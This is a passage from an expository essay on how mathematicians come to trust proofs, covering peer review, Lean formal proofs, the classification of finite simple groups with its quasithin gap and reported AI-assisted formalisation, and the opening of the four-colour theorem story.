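# Mathematics that even specialists cannot share: enormous proofs, computer proofs and the abc dispute

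## How mathematicians come to accept a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from axioms and established results. In principle, anyone with the right training can confirm the theorem by reading the argument, without trusting its author. This is the usual reason for treating mathematics as more certain than the laboratory sciences.

Some proofs do not fit this picture. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages by many authors. The proofs of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) and the Kepler conjecture (on the densest way to pack equal spheres) depend on computer calculations that nobody can follow by hand. The Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki says that a theory he published online in 2012 proves the abc conjecture, a statement about adding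 whole numbers, but few other people say they understand the theory. In 2026 the company OpenAI published proofs that its AI models had written. To see what goes wrong in such cases, one has to know how mathematicians normally come to accept a proof, which is much less like checking a sum than outsiders suppose.

### Proof on paper and formal proof

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof is one line:

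> Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2(a + b), which is even.

Any mathematician would accept this, although it leaves something out. It uses the distributive law, that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), without mentioning it, and that law itself needs a proof from the definition of the numbers. A formal proof omits nothing of the kind. Its author writes it in an artificial language so exact that a computer can check every step. Here is the same theorem in Lean, one such language:

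```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem (the sign ∃ means "there exists"). The `obtain` lines pick out a and b. The last line gives a + b as the number c, replaces m and n by 2a and 2b, and cites the distributive law by its library name, `Nat.mul_add`. Lean rejects the proof without that name.

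Published proofs leave out much more than trivial steps such as applying the distributive law. Authors write "it is easy to see that" because a proof with every step would be too long to take in. Usually they have worked through the missing steps and cut them for brevity. But *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) cites the philosopher Don Fallis's observation that authors also skip steps they never tried to verify directly, and that their colleagues sometimes find this acceptable.

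### Referees, reuse and trust

A mathematician with a new proof usually starts by telling someone. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe the author running into the hall to find a listener and taking over a colleague's blackboard. If friends find the idea believable, the author writes it up and circulates a draft, now as a preprint on a public server. The author then submits it to a journal, whose editor asks a specialist in the subject, called a referee, to read it before publication.

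Referees seldom check a proof line by line. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and about a hundred technical reports. An expert who has already struggled with the problem knows where the difficulty must lie, so one interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37. Parts that look routine get less attention, and so does work by authors with good records. Editors mostly ask for a single report because reading a proof properly takes so much work. The interviewees put the average time at eight to ten hours, though one thought fifty hours not unusual and another remembered doing nothing else for six weeks.

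Referees rarely find an outright error. Much more often they find a gap, a step that does not follow or that the author has not shown to follow, and ask the author to fill it. Usually the author can. Andrew Wiles answered many such questions from his referee Nick Katz about his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, until one exposed a real flaw, which Katz had also missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles later repaired it. But Greiffenhagen also heard of papers where the author stays convinced, the referee stays unconvinced, and neither has an argument that would persuade the other, as in the abc dispute on a much larger scale. One editor could get nobody to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

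Nobody seems to have measured well how reliably refereeing catches errors. Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors in 2009 and heard back from 13. Six thought that a referee should check all the proofs in detail, five thought that checking some was enough, and the editors' average guess was that 52 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. With so few replies this is only an impression, though it comes from the people who read the reports. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, whom they quote, goes further and thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not seriously refereed. Greiffenhagen's editors were more positive and valued refereeing for adding what one of them called "a bit of certainty".

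Mathematicians become more certain of a theorem as it is used. Someone who wants to build on a theorem will test it in ways a referee does not. Mistakes typically come to light this way, and often the original author finds them. De Millo and colleagues give the example of forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood it at first. Other mathematicians then recast it in algebraic terms, connected it with more familiar logic and generalised it, and by 1979 graduate students routinely learned it. A proof that reaches the textbooks has generally gone through several such rewritings. A theorem that nobody uses gains little certainty after its one referee has checked it.

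Most mathematicians have not read the proofs of most of the theorems they know. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student which results one could cite without having read the papers. He was suspicious of the practice, but when he asked, people could explain the proof or send him to someone who would. He also learned which published theorems the specialists knew to be false.

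Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony, and mathematicians disagree about how much of it to allow. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes a split between those who would never use a result without understanding its whole proof and those who accept a division of labour. The stricter position is hard to follow in practice. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, on a 1,728-page preprint by Frederick Almgren. Its theorem is fundamental, but Hales thought he would be lucky to work through the preprint in a year, and he wondered whether the reputations of its author and editors were reason enough to cite it.

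Many mathematicians compromise by waiting until several experts have checked a proof. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit on the grounds that experts with different backgrounds test a proof in different ways, so each one who finds nothing wrong makes a serious error less likely. That seems right, but it requires enough experts who can read the proof. It also helps if the proof is what *Dialogue Types* calls transferable, meaning that a competent reader already believes its premises and would accept its inferences after thinking them over herself. Trusting a colleague about a transferable proof is fairly harmless because a doubter can check it, but a doubter can't do this when a proof is too long for anyone to survey.

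### Proof as a social process, and as a means to understanding

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis opposed the idea, held in their own field, that programmers should verify programs with long chains of formal logic, as mathematicians supposedly verify theorems. They argued that mathematicians don't work this way. In their view, a proof is a message to other mathematicians and only one step towards confidence. Readers put it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise the result, use it and connect it with other fields, and after enough of this they regard the theorem as established. They gave the example of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find the other's error, neither could. A third group then produced a proof that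 agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues concluded that even a proof consisting entirely of calculation may be wrong, and because all the proofs were ugly, they suspected that the theorem itself needed rethinking.

They also predicted that formal verification of programs would fail. They argued that nobody would sketch a verification on a napkin or want to read one, so nobody would paraphrase it, generalise it or borrow from it, and people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

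Thurston reached a similar view of mathematics as a working mathematician. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published an article against speculative mathematics, citing his work as an example. Thurston wrote his essay in reply, partly to defend his own record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this context. In it, he rejected the assumption that mathematicians make progress by proving theorems, and wrote that what they do is find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics.

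Thurston illustrated what understanding involves by listing seven ways to think of the derivative of a function, including as a ratio of infinitesimal changes, the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best straight-line approximation near a point. He remembered absorbing each of them separately. He observed that the differences between them start to disappear once somebody translates them into precise definitions, which would mean that much of what an expert knows is never written down.

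This makes it hard to pass the knowledge on. Within a subfield, one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. Outsiders may get nothing from either. Thurston had seen it go both well and badly. It went badly early in his career, when he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations (roughly, ways of slicing a space into layers) and published them in the usual terse style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and by the time of the essay he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what specialists had known in those early years.

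When William Thurston moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he focused on explaining how he thought. He posted notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts. For other parts, the reverse was true. Nobody in the room had the background to follow many of the remaining parts in under an hour. The field thrived, and other people found their own proofs of his theorem.

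Jaffe and Quinn admired Thurston's essay but were not persuaded. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* they objected that he had steered away from "truth in advertising" and from the goal of a proof in the written record. His own account partly supports them. Mathematicians began citing his theorem on the basis of the available documentation, the opinion of experts he had talked to, and belief in him personally. *Mathematical Illustration* still describes the proof as never fully published, but Thurston held that published work by himself and others documented the theorem well enough. Accepting the theorem this way worked because he was reliable and willing to spend years explaining, whereas readers without such an author have only the document to rely on.

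### The formalist reply and the proof assistant

Thurston thought formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected software for writing them to become common before long. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) defend formal proofs in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They accept that mathematics is a social activity but argue that this is no objection to formal checking.

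De Millo and colleagues had based much of their argument on length, estimating that a formal proof of one conjecture of Ramanujan's would take two thousand pages. Asperti and colleagues answer with a comparison that W. D. Maurer made in 1979. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. Similarly, a proof checker can rely on lemmas it has already checked instead of unfolding a proof down to the axioms. By 2009 there were verified compilers and formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the prime number theorem, each proof some tens of thousands of lines long.

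Their other main argument, about elegance, is that mathematicians would have to give up some theorems if they accepted only readable proofs. There is no fixed ratio between the length of a statement and the length of its shortest proof, so some short statements have only enormous proofs.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, adds in a comment on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor* that De Millo and colleagues had attacked a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held. The formalists have clearly won on feasibility. But the compiler comparison concedes something, because people trust a compiler's output without reading it. Formal proof also arrived slowly in mathematics itself. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) still concludes that formal derivations cannot raise our confidence in most important theorems "in the present state of knowledge", a qualification that has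 mattered more each year since.

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most widely used; Coq (now Rocq) and HOL Light are older examples. The user imports results that earlier contributors have proved, states the new theorem, and builds the proof with tactics, which are commands such as `obtain` and `rw` above that generate the detailed steps. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks whether each step is valid.

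Lean's kernel checks proofs by type-checking. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as "number" or "text", and a type-checker catches a program that puts text where it needs a number. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. A sound kernel rejects any invalid step, whether it came from a person, a buggy tactic or an AI model's guess.

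Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* gives 285,000 and 135,000, many of which software generated automatically. Van Doorn's *2 million* (2025) announced that the library had reached two million lines of code on 28 October 2025. Kevin Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of them were blank. Later proofs can use anything in the library, so strangers can build on one another's work without trusting one another. De Millo and colleagues thought formal verifications could never be reused in this way.

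A machine check leaves two things open. One is whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone had typed `m + n = c` instead of `m + n = 2 * c` in the example. Lean would accept a proof of `even_add_even`, but the theorem would establish only that the sum equals some number, not that it is even. This mistake is easy to spot in three lines, but a research theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that the step from an informal requirement to a formal text must itself be informal. Maurer agreed that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, and that neither is valid without the other. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes the same distinction for proofs by AI. A formal certificate covers the proposition as encoded, and somebody still has to judge whether that matches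 the published claim.

The other open question is whether the checker is sound, which can be tested by checking the proof again with different software. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several separate checkers that accept all of Mathlib, an export of 112 million lines, the fastest in about a minute. In June 2026 the Lean project announced Comparator, a tool that exports a proof and re-checks it independently. This seems the smaller of the two worries, because if one faulty checker accepts a bad proof, another will probably reject it, whereas no number of checkers can detect a misstated theorem.

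### Correct, understood, shared

A result is correct if its proof holds, and readers or a machine can check that without grasping why the proof works. A person understands the result if they know the ideas well enough to explain the proof, repair it and use it elsewhere. The result is shared once other people understand it too. When Thurston first proved his theorem about three-dimensional spaces, it was correct and he understood it, but almost nobody else did. Forcing went from barely understood to shared in about fifteen years, while foliation theory became somewhat less widely understood over time.

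For an ordinary paper, checking, understanding and persuasion go together, because people have to understand the proof to check it, and the author has to explain it to persuade them. Four things mainly separate them: length, calculation, unfamiliar concepts and machine authorship. No single person can read the whole classification of finite simple groups, so the understanding of it is spread over many specialists and can disappear as they retire. Computers worked through the cases of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and Hales eventually started a project, Flyspeck, to have proof assistants check his proof of the latter. Mochizuki's theory uses concepts so unfamiliar that a trained reader can go through the text without grasping the ideas. When an AI system has written a proof, there may be no person who ever understood it, and so no author for a referee to ask about a gap.

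## The classification of finite simple groups

A proof can be too long for even specialists to read in full. The classification of finite simple groups probably has the longest proof in mathematics, although the theorem can be stated in one sentence and its simplest cases are exercises for undergraduates. More than a hundred people wrote parts of the proof, and one large part existed only as an incomplete manuscript for over twenty years after they considered the proof finished.

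### Groups and simple groups

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, a cube has 24 rotations, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. One rotation followed by another gives another of the 24, and each rotation has one that undoes it. Testa (2026), in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, formally defines a group as a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The order of a group is the number of elements in it.

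An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, made up of three rotations (including the identity, which is the rotation through zero degrees) and three reflections. The rotations form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. So do the identity and any one reflection. Conjugating an element x by an element g means replacing x with gxg⁻¹. A subgroup is normal if conjugation by every element of the group maps it to itself. Conjugating a rotation of the triangle always gives a rotation, so the rotations form a normal subgroup. Conjugating a reflection by a rotation can give the reflection in a different line, so the identity and one reflection do not form a normal subgroup.

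A group G with a normal subgroup N splits into N and a quotient group, G/N. For the triangle, the quotient has two elements, which correspond to leaving the triangle face up and turning it over. A simple group has more than one element, and its only normal subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so it doesn't split into smaller groups. Adding hours on a five-hour clock gives a simple group, because the order of a subgroup divides the order of the group and five is prime. The group for a six-hour clock is not simple, because the hours 0, 2 and 4 form a normal subgroup. The smallest simple group that doesn't come from a clock consists of the 60 rotations of an icosahedron.

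Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and by the Jordan–Hölder theorem the pieces are the same however the group is split. This is why people compare simple groups to atoms or prime numbers, but the pieces don't determine the group. For example, addition on a six-hour clock and the symmetries of an equilateral triangle form different groups, though both break down into a piece of order 2 and a piece of order 3. Hours can be added in any sequence, but rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. Aschbacher (1979), who proved much of the classification, accepted that determining the simple groups would leave many questions about finite groups open, but expected it to settle many others.

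The theorem states:

Every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a group of Lie type, or one of 26 sporadic groups.

The cyclic groups of prime order work like addition on a clock with a prime number of hours. An alternating group consists of the rearrangements of n objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The groups of Lie type form sixteen infinite families, built mostly from matrices over finite number systems. The sporadic groups belong to no infinite family. Émile Mathieu found five of them in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another until 1965. *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) describes the next nine years as a gold rush that turned up the other twenty-one. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

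Ronald Solomon, another of the main contributors, told Plus Magazine that the classifiers wanted something like a periodic table, except that chemists never claimed to have proved theirs complete. He said a lot of people would be somewhat embarrassed if somebody discovered a new finite simple group next year.

### Why no simple group has 56 elements

Most of the work is showing that no group outside the list is simple. For a single small order, this may take only a few lines. Suppose a group G has 56 = 8 × 7 elements.

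The argument uses three theorems that the Norwegian mathematician Ludwig Sylow published in 1872. The highest powers of 2 and 7 that divide 56 are 8 and 7, so G has at least one subgroup of order 8 and at least one of order 7. Any two subgroups of order 7 are conjugate, meaning that conjugation by some element of G turns one into the other, and so are any two of order 8. The number of subgroups of order 7 must divide 8 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 7, so it is either 1 or 8.

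If G has only one subgroup of order 7, conjugation maps that subgroup to itself, so it is normal and G is not simple.

If there are eight subgroups of order 7, any two of them share only the identity, because the elements they share form a subgroup whose order divides 7. Each of the eight then has six elements that are in none of the others, which makes 8 × 6 = 48 elements and leaves only 8 elements of G. A subgroup of order 8 can't contain any of the 48, since each of those generates a subgroup of order 7, and 7 does not divide 8. It must consist of the eight remaining elements, so there is only one such subgroup. It is therefore normal, and again G is not simple.

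Anyone who knows Sylow's theorems can check this proof, explain why it works and teach it in five minutes. The full classification also divides into cases, each ending in a contradiction or a group on the list. But this kind of counting deals with only one order at a time and is inconclusive for many orders.

### The general strategy

Group theorists deal with all orders at once by arguing from a smallest counterexample. Suppose some finite simple group is missing from the list, and let G be one of the smallest. The simple pieces of every proper subgroup of G are smaller than G, so they are all on the list. The task is to use this knowledge of G's subgroups to show that G was on the list after all.

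The classification starts from a 255-page paper of 1963, in which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every group of odd order is solvable, meaning that it breaks down entirely into cyclic groups of prime order. The missing group G is simple and not cyclic, so it can't be solvable, and its order must be even. Every group of even order contains an involution, an element other than the identity that undoes itself, as a reflection does.

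In 1954, at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from the centralizer of one of its involutions, which is the set of all elements that commute with that involution. He and K. A. Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can have a given centralizer, so one can start from a possible centralizer and work out which simple groups have it. Zvonimir Janko did this in 1965 with a centralizer built from a group of order 2 and the 60 rotations of the icosahedron. He found a group of order 175,560, the first new sporadic group in nearly a century.

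Testa's example of 3 × 3 matrices shows that some centralizers reveal more about a group than others. The matrices have determinant 1 and entries in a finite number system of q elements. If q is odd, the diagonal matrix with entries −1, −1, 1 is an involution. The matrices that commute with it have a 2 × 2 block in one corner and a single entry in the other, so the centralizer contains a smaller relative of the whole group. If q is a power of 2, then −1 equals 1 and that matrix is the identity. A typical involution then has a centralizer made of triangular matrices, which is a solvable group and provides much less information about the whole group. The classifiers therefore had to use other methods for groups that resemble matrix groups in characteristic 2 (those where q is a power of 2).

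Each completed case is a theorem of its own. In 1964 Daniel Gorenstein and John Walter determined every finite group whose Sylow 2-subgroups are dihedral. A Sylow 2-subgroup is a subgroup whose order is the highest power of 2 dividing the order of the whole group, and it is dihedral if it has the same structure as the symmetries of a regular polygon. Among the groups they found, the only simple ones are one family of 2 × 2 matrix groups and the alternating group on seven symbols. Testa stresses that Gorenstein and Walter also had to cover groups that are not simple, because later arguments apply such theorems to the subgroups of a hypothetical G, and these need not be simple.

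For most of the 1960s nobody had a plan for the whole classification. Gorenstein presented one in Chicago in 1972. According to *Big mathematics*, a history of the project in the EMS Magazine (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), he divided the problem into several layers of cases and pointed out which ones existing papers covered, where he had an idea, and where he expected trouble. Participants told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had looked good but completely unrealistic. The plan let a young mathematician work on one case without mastering the rest. Gorenstein tracked progress and assigned tasks, and colleagues called him the CEO or the godfather of the classification. In 1976 Jon Alperin wrote to Feit that the ball game was over.

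### How long the proof is

Estimates of the proof's length vary by a factor of three. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, gives 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages in 300 to 500 articles. In 1994, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon put it at "somewhere between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages", in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians (quoted in Remmert and Waldecker). Scientific American reported 15,000 pages in 2015, but added that some people thought the number was closer to 10,000.

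These are rough estimates, and a better count would need an agreed list of the papers that make up the proof. Many authors weren't working on the classification when they proved results it uses, and Remmert and Waldecker are undecided about whether a theorem proved out of general interest counts as a contribution. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon also mention duplication and false starts. This uncertainty makes the proof harder to check, because anyone confirming that every part is correct must first know what the parts are.

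Testa notes that many steps in the proof rely on substantial computer calculations about particular groups, and that many of these calculations have never been thoroughly checked.

### The quasithin gap

The completion of the classification has no exact date. Steingart gives 1981 for the official declaration, *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) gives 1983 for the announcement, and others say "around 1980". No single paper finished the proof, so these dates mark a premature consensus among specialists that it was complete.

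The missing part concerned the groups that resemble matrix groups in characteristic 2. For these, Gorenstein's programme used elements of odd prime order instead of involutions. The number e(G) measures how many independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order there are in certain subgroups tied to the prime 2. When e(G) is at least 3, there are enough of these elements for their centralizers to be used as centralizers of involutions are elsewhere. In the quasithin case, where e(G) is 2, there are too few, and the usual methods fail.

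Geoff Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups, but he never published the work. Aschbacher writes in *Quasithin Groups* that a few people had copies of a large manuscript, which Mason had sent out slowly, section by section, and that they realised only years later that it was incomplete. By then Aschbacher had written a continuation that began where the manuscript stopped and assumed Mason's stated results. He now thought that lemmas were missing even from the part Mason had covered, though he added that he had read the manuscript only superficially. If one of the leaders of the field had not read it closely, others could easily have assumed that somebody else had.

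In January 1996 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again, aiming for a more general theorem than Mason's, according to a progress report also titled *Quasithin Groups* (1998). They published the proof in 2004 in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. Counting from 1981, mathematicians had regarded the classification as a theorem for 23 years before it had a complete written proof.

Not everyone had accepted the classification as proved. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that the proof had been "a bit controversial" even in the eighties. The best-known sceptic was Jean-Pierre Serre. In an interview on receiving the Abel Prize in 2003, he recalled arguing for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. They would answer that the quasithin case just hadn't been written up, and he could not see how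 that differed from a gap.

In the meantime, other mathematicians used the theorem, often noting in their papers that they depended on it. In 1979 Aschbacher had listed some old problems that the classification would help to solve. One was Frobenius's conjecture that if n divides the order of a finite group and the equation xⁿ = 1 has exactly n solutions in the group, then those solutions form a subgroup. Nobuo Iiyori and Hiroyoshi Yamaki used the classification to complete a proof in 1991. Strictly, their proof was conditional until 2004. Nothing they had relied on turned out to be false, but this was partly luck, because the unfinished cases could have included an undiscovered simple group.

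A smaller gap was found later, and Koichiro Harada and Solomon published a repair in 2008. The original authors had accidentally left out a case involving groups that are slightly larger than the sporadic group M22 and have it as a quotient. An early calculation had been wrong about which such groups exist, so nobody had looked at all of them. The omitted case produced no new simple group.

Aschbacher argued in 2005 that a proof of this length almost certainly contains errors, but that each is very likely to be easy to correct, so the theorem is very probably true. The M22 case fits this view better than the quasithin case, which took two experts eight years to repair. Still, that repair did not change the list of groups. Several sporadic groups were discovered when someone working through a case could not reach a contradiction, so the fact that careful people later worked through omitted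 cases and found no new groups is some evidence for the list.

### Rewriting the proof

In the 1980s Gorenstein and Lyons, soon joined by Solomon, set out to rewrite the proof in one place. Their second-generation proof is a series of books that starts from a stated set of background results and uses methods developed after work on the first proof began. Knowing the full list of finite simple groups also lets them organise the cases more efficiently. Aschbacher and Smith wrote their quasithin volumes so that the new proof could use them.

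The American Mathematical Society published the first volume in 1994 and the tenth in 2023. Inna Capdeboscq co-authored the last two of these. In *The state of finite simple groups*, a November discussion on the Lean users' forum, Wu (2024) described the final volumes as nearly complete and the whole series as about 5,000 pages long. Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher, Gernot Stroth and others have pursued a different approach to the characteristic 2 groups, which Aschbacher has called a third-generation programme.

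The rewriting has taken longer than the decades of intensive work on the original, and fewer and fewer people are left who can do it. Gorenstein died in 1992, Michio Suzuki in 1998, Feit in 2004, Janko in 2022 and Alperin in 2025. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report, already listed Solomon as professor emeritus. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a 350-page outline of how the original proof fits together. It will help newcomers find the right paper, but they would still have to learn to read it.

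### Formal proofs

The odd order theorem was the first major part of the classification to get a formal proof. Georges Gonthier and a team at Microsoft Research and Inria, the French institute for computer science, completed it in the proof assistant Coq in 2012, after six years. They followed a later, tidier version of the argument, published in two books, and also had to formalise a good deal of ordinary algebra. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, counts the project among the early ones that stuck to fairly self-contained areas. By the higher estimates, the full classification is some forty to sixty times as long as Feit and Thompson's paper, so formalising it at the same pace would have taken two to four centuries, though later work could have reused the algebra.

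Even stating the classification formally takes work, because the statement has to define every family and all 26 sporadic groups. In a 2019 talk, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, Floris van Doorn presented a version in Lean, without a proof. In the discussion that Wu started, Mario Carneiro recalled that people had suggested definitions like "the simple group of such-and-such an order", which are technically correct but useless for proving anything. Kevin Buzzard thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise the proof because it was so long. But he pointed out that its arguments need much less machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and proposed the proof as a standard challenge for AI. Johan Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if an AI system did the proofs.

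In March 2026, Testa still called formalising the classification a daunting challenge. In September, Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) presented formal constructions of eight families and fifteen sporadic groups, with proofs that they are simple. Constructing the groups and proving them simple is the easier half of the theorem, and Höhn did not address whether the list is complete.

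On 26 October 2026, the start-up Axiom announced that it had formalised the whole proof. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than twenty times the size of Mathlib a year earlier. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they followed the first-generation proof, with all its scattered papers, and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Their project page gives a count of 715 papers and books.

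Along the way Axiom found errors in the published papers. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or forgotten hypotheses, but 34 were serious enough that the company called them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with groups where the centralizer of an involution has an unexpected normal subgroup of odd order. Cureton and colleagues describe an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says more bluntly that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. If so, Aschbacher was right again to expect that errors could be corrected, but for more than two decades after the quasithin repair, mathematicians relied on an argument that did not work as printed.

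All this is Axiom's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in it. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes Axiom as a $1.6 billion start-up. The claim is at least unusually easy to test, because Axiom has published the code. Outsiders can run the proof through a separate checker and see whether it relies on any extra assumptions. They also need to read the final statement, including its definitions of the sixteen families and the sporadic groups, to make sure it is the classification theorem. This is much less work than reading 10,000 pages, but it needs people who know the groups.

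### Who knows the classification theorem?

Steingart, a historian of mathematics, argues that much of the proof was knowledge that group theorists carried in their heads. They passed on their methods through conversation and teaching, and the printed papers were a kind of shorthand for arguments readers had already learned in person. She sees a danger of "uninvention" from the 1980s on, a word sociologists have also used about nuclear weapons. The papers would still be in the library, but hardly anybody would know how to find the right ones and fit them together. In her account, this was why the specialists decided to write a second-generation proof.

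Remmert and Waldecker's research supports the claim about conversation. They describe a year-long programme in Chicago in 1960–61 that brought most of the central figures together, and another at Princeton in 1968–69 with $133,500 from the US Air Force. One participant from East Germany vividly remembered Thompson lecturing at Oberwolfach in 1960 on an early stage of the odd order theorem, long before it was in print. They also found many relevant Soviet publications from 1950 to 1985, but hardly any sign that mathematicians on either side of the Iron Curtain cited work on the classification from the other side. This would be expected if papers spread poorly without personal contact, although language and politics could also explain it.

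The quasithin episode partly fits Steingart's account. Aschbacher and Smith could repair the gap because they had spent decades in the field, and if it had stayed hidden until they and their colleagues were gone, there might have been nobody left to repair it. But the episode also complicates the account, because the specialists' close contact had helped keep the gap hidden. They told one another that Mason had done the quasithin case, and they trusted one another enough to accept this. Anyone working only from the published papers would have noticed at once that none covered it.

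Nobody has worked through the entire proof, which raises the philosophical question of how we know the theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell start from Steingart's history in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) and argue that any good account of this knowledge has to be fundamentally social. Testimony normally goes back to somebody who knows the thing in question, but nobody knows the whole proof at first hand. An account without a group, in which each mathematician knows her own part and takes the rest on testimony, therefore runs into difficulty. One might conclude that the community knows the theorem although none of its members does, much as an orchestra can play a symphony that no single player could.

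Between 1981 and 2004, however, the community believed the theorem, the theorem was true, and Gorenstein's programme gave every part its place, but the community did not have a proof. Its members' confidence did not reveal this, because each of them reasonably supposed that another had checked the missing part. So if a group can know a theorem by proof, it needs more than organisation and mutual trust. Somebody must actually have the argument for each part, and somebody must make sure of that. From 2004 the classification seemed to meet this condition. The faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem suggests that it may not quite have done so, unless people can know a theorem through a proof with a repairable mistake. I think we have to allow that they can, or hardly anyone would know any theorem with a long proof.

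If outsiders confirm Axiom's project, it also changes what uninvention would mean. The agents and their supervisors used the scattered papers that Steingart expected only group theorists to be able to assemble, and produced a version of the proof that a computer can re-check after all the original authors have died. But nobody can learn finite group theory by reading 43 million lines of Lean. A student who wants to understand why every finite simple group has to be on the list still needs the second-generation volumes, and preferably help from one of the people who wrote them.

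## The four-colour theorem and the 200-terabyte proof

People wrote nearly all of the classification of finite simple groups by hand, so almost every page has had at least one person who followed it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem with calculations that nobody has ever followed. The theorem is much easier to state than the classification:

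Four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour.

Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan soon proved that five countries can't all border one another, and many amateurs have since mistaken this for a proof of the theorem. But a country and a ring of five neighbours around it need four colours, even though no four of the six all border one another. De Morgan's proof likewise left open the possibility that some map needs five colours without having five countries that all border one another.

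### Kempe's false proof

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one pointed out that it was wrong until 1890. All the correct proofs still use his method.

To restate the problem, one can mark a point in each country and join the points of neighbouring countries by a line across their border. Kempe suggested doing this on tracing paper, in a passage that *Supplement. The Four-Color Theorem* reproduces. The task is then to colour the points, or vertices, so that no line, or edge, has the same colour at both ends. Extra edges only make this harder, so one can add edges until every region, including the one outside, is a triangle. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

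Suppose there are V vertices, E edges and F triangles. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Every triangle has three edges and every edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Every edge has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2E. Adding 6 − degree over all the vertices therefore gives

> 6V − 2E = 6V − 6E + 6F = 6 × 2 = 12.

The sum is positive, so at least one vertex has degree five or less.

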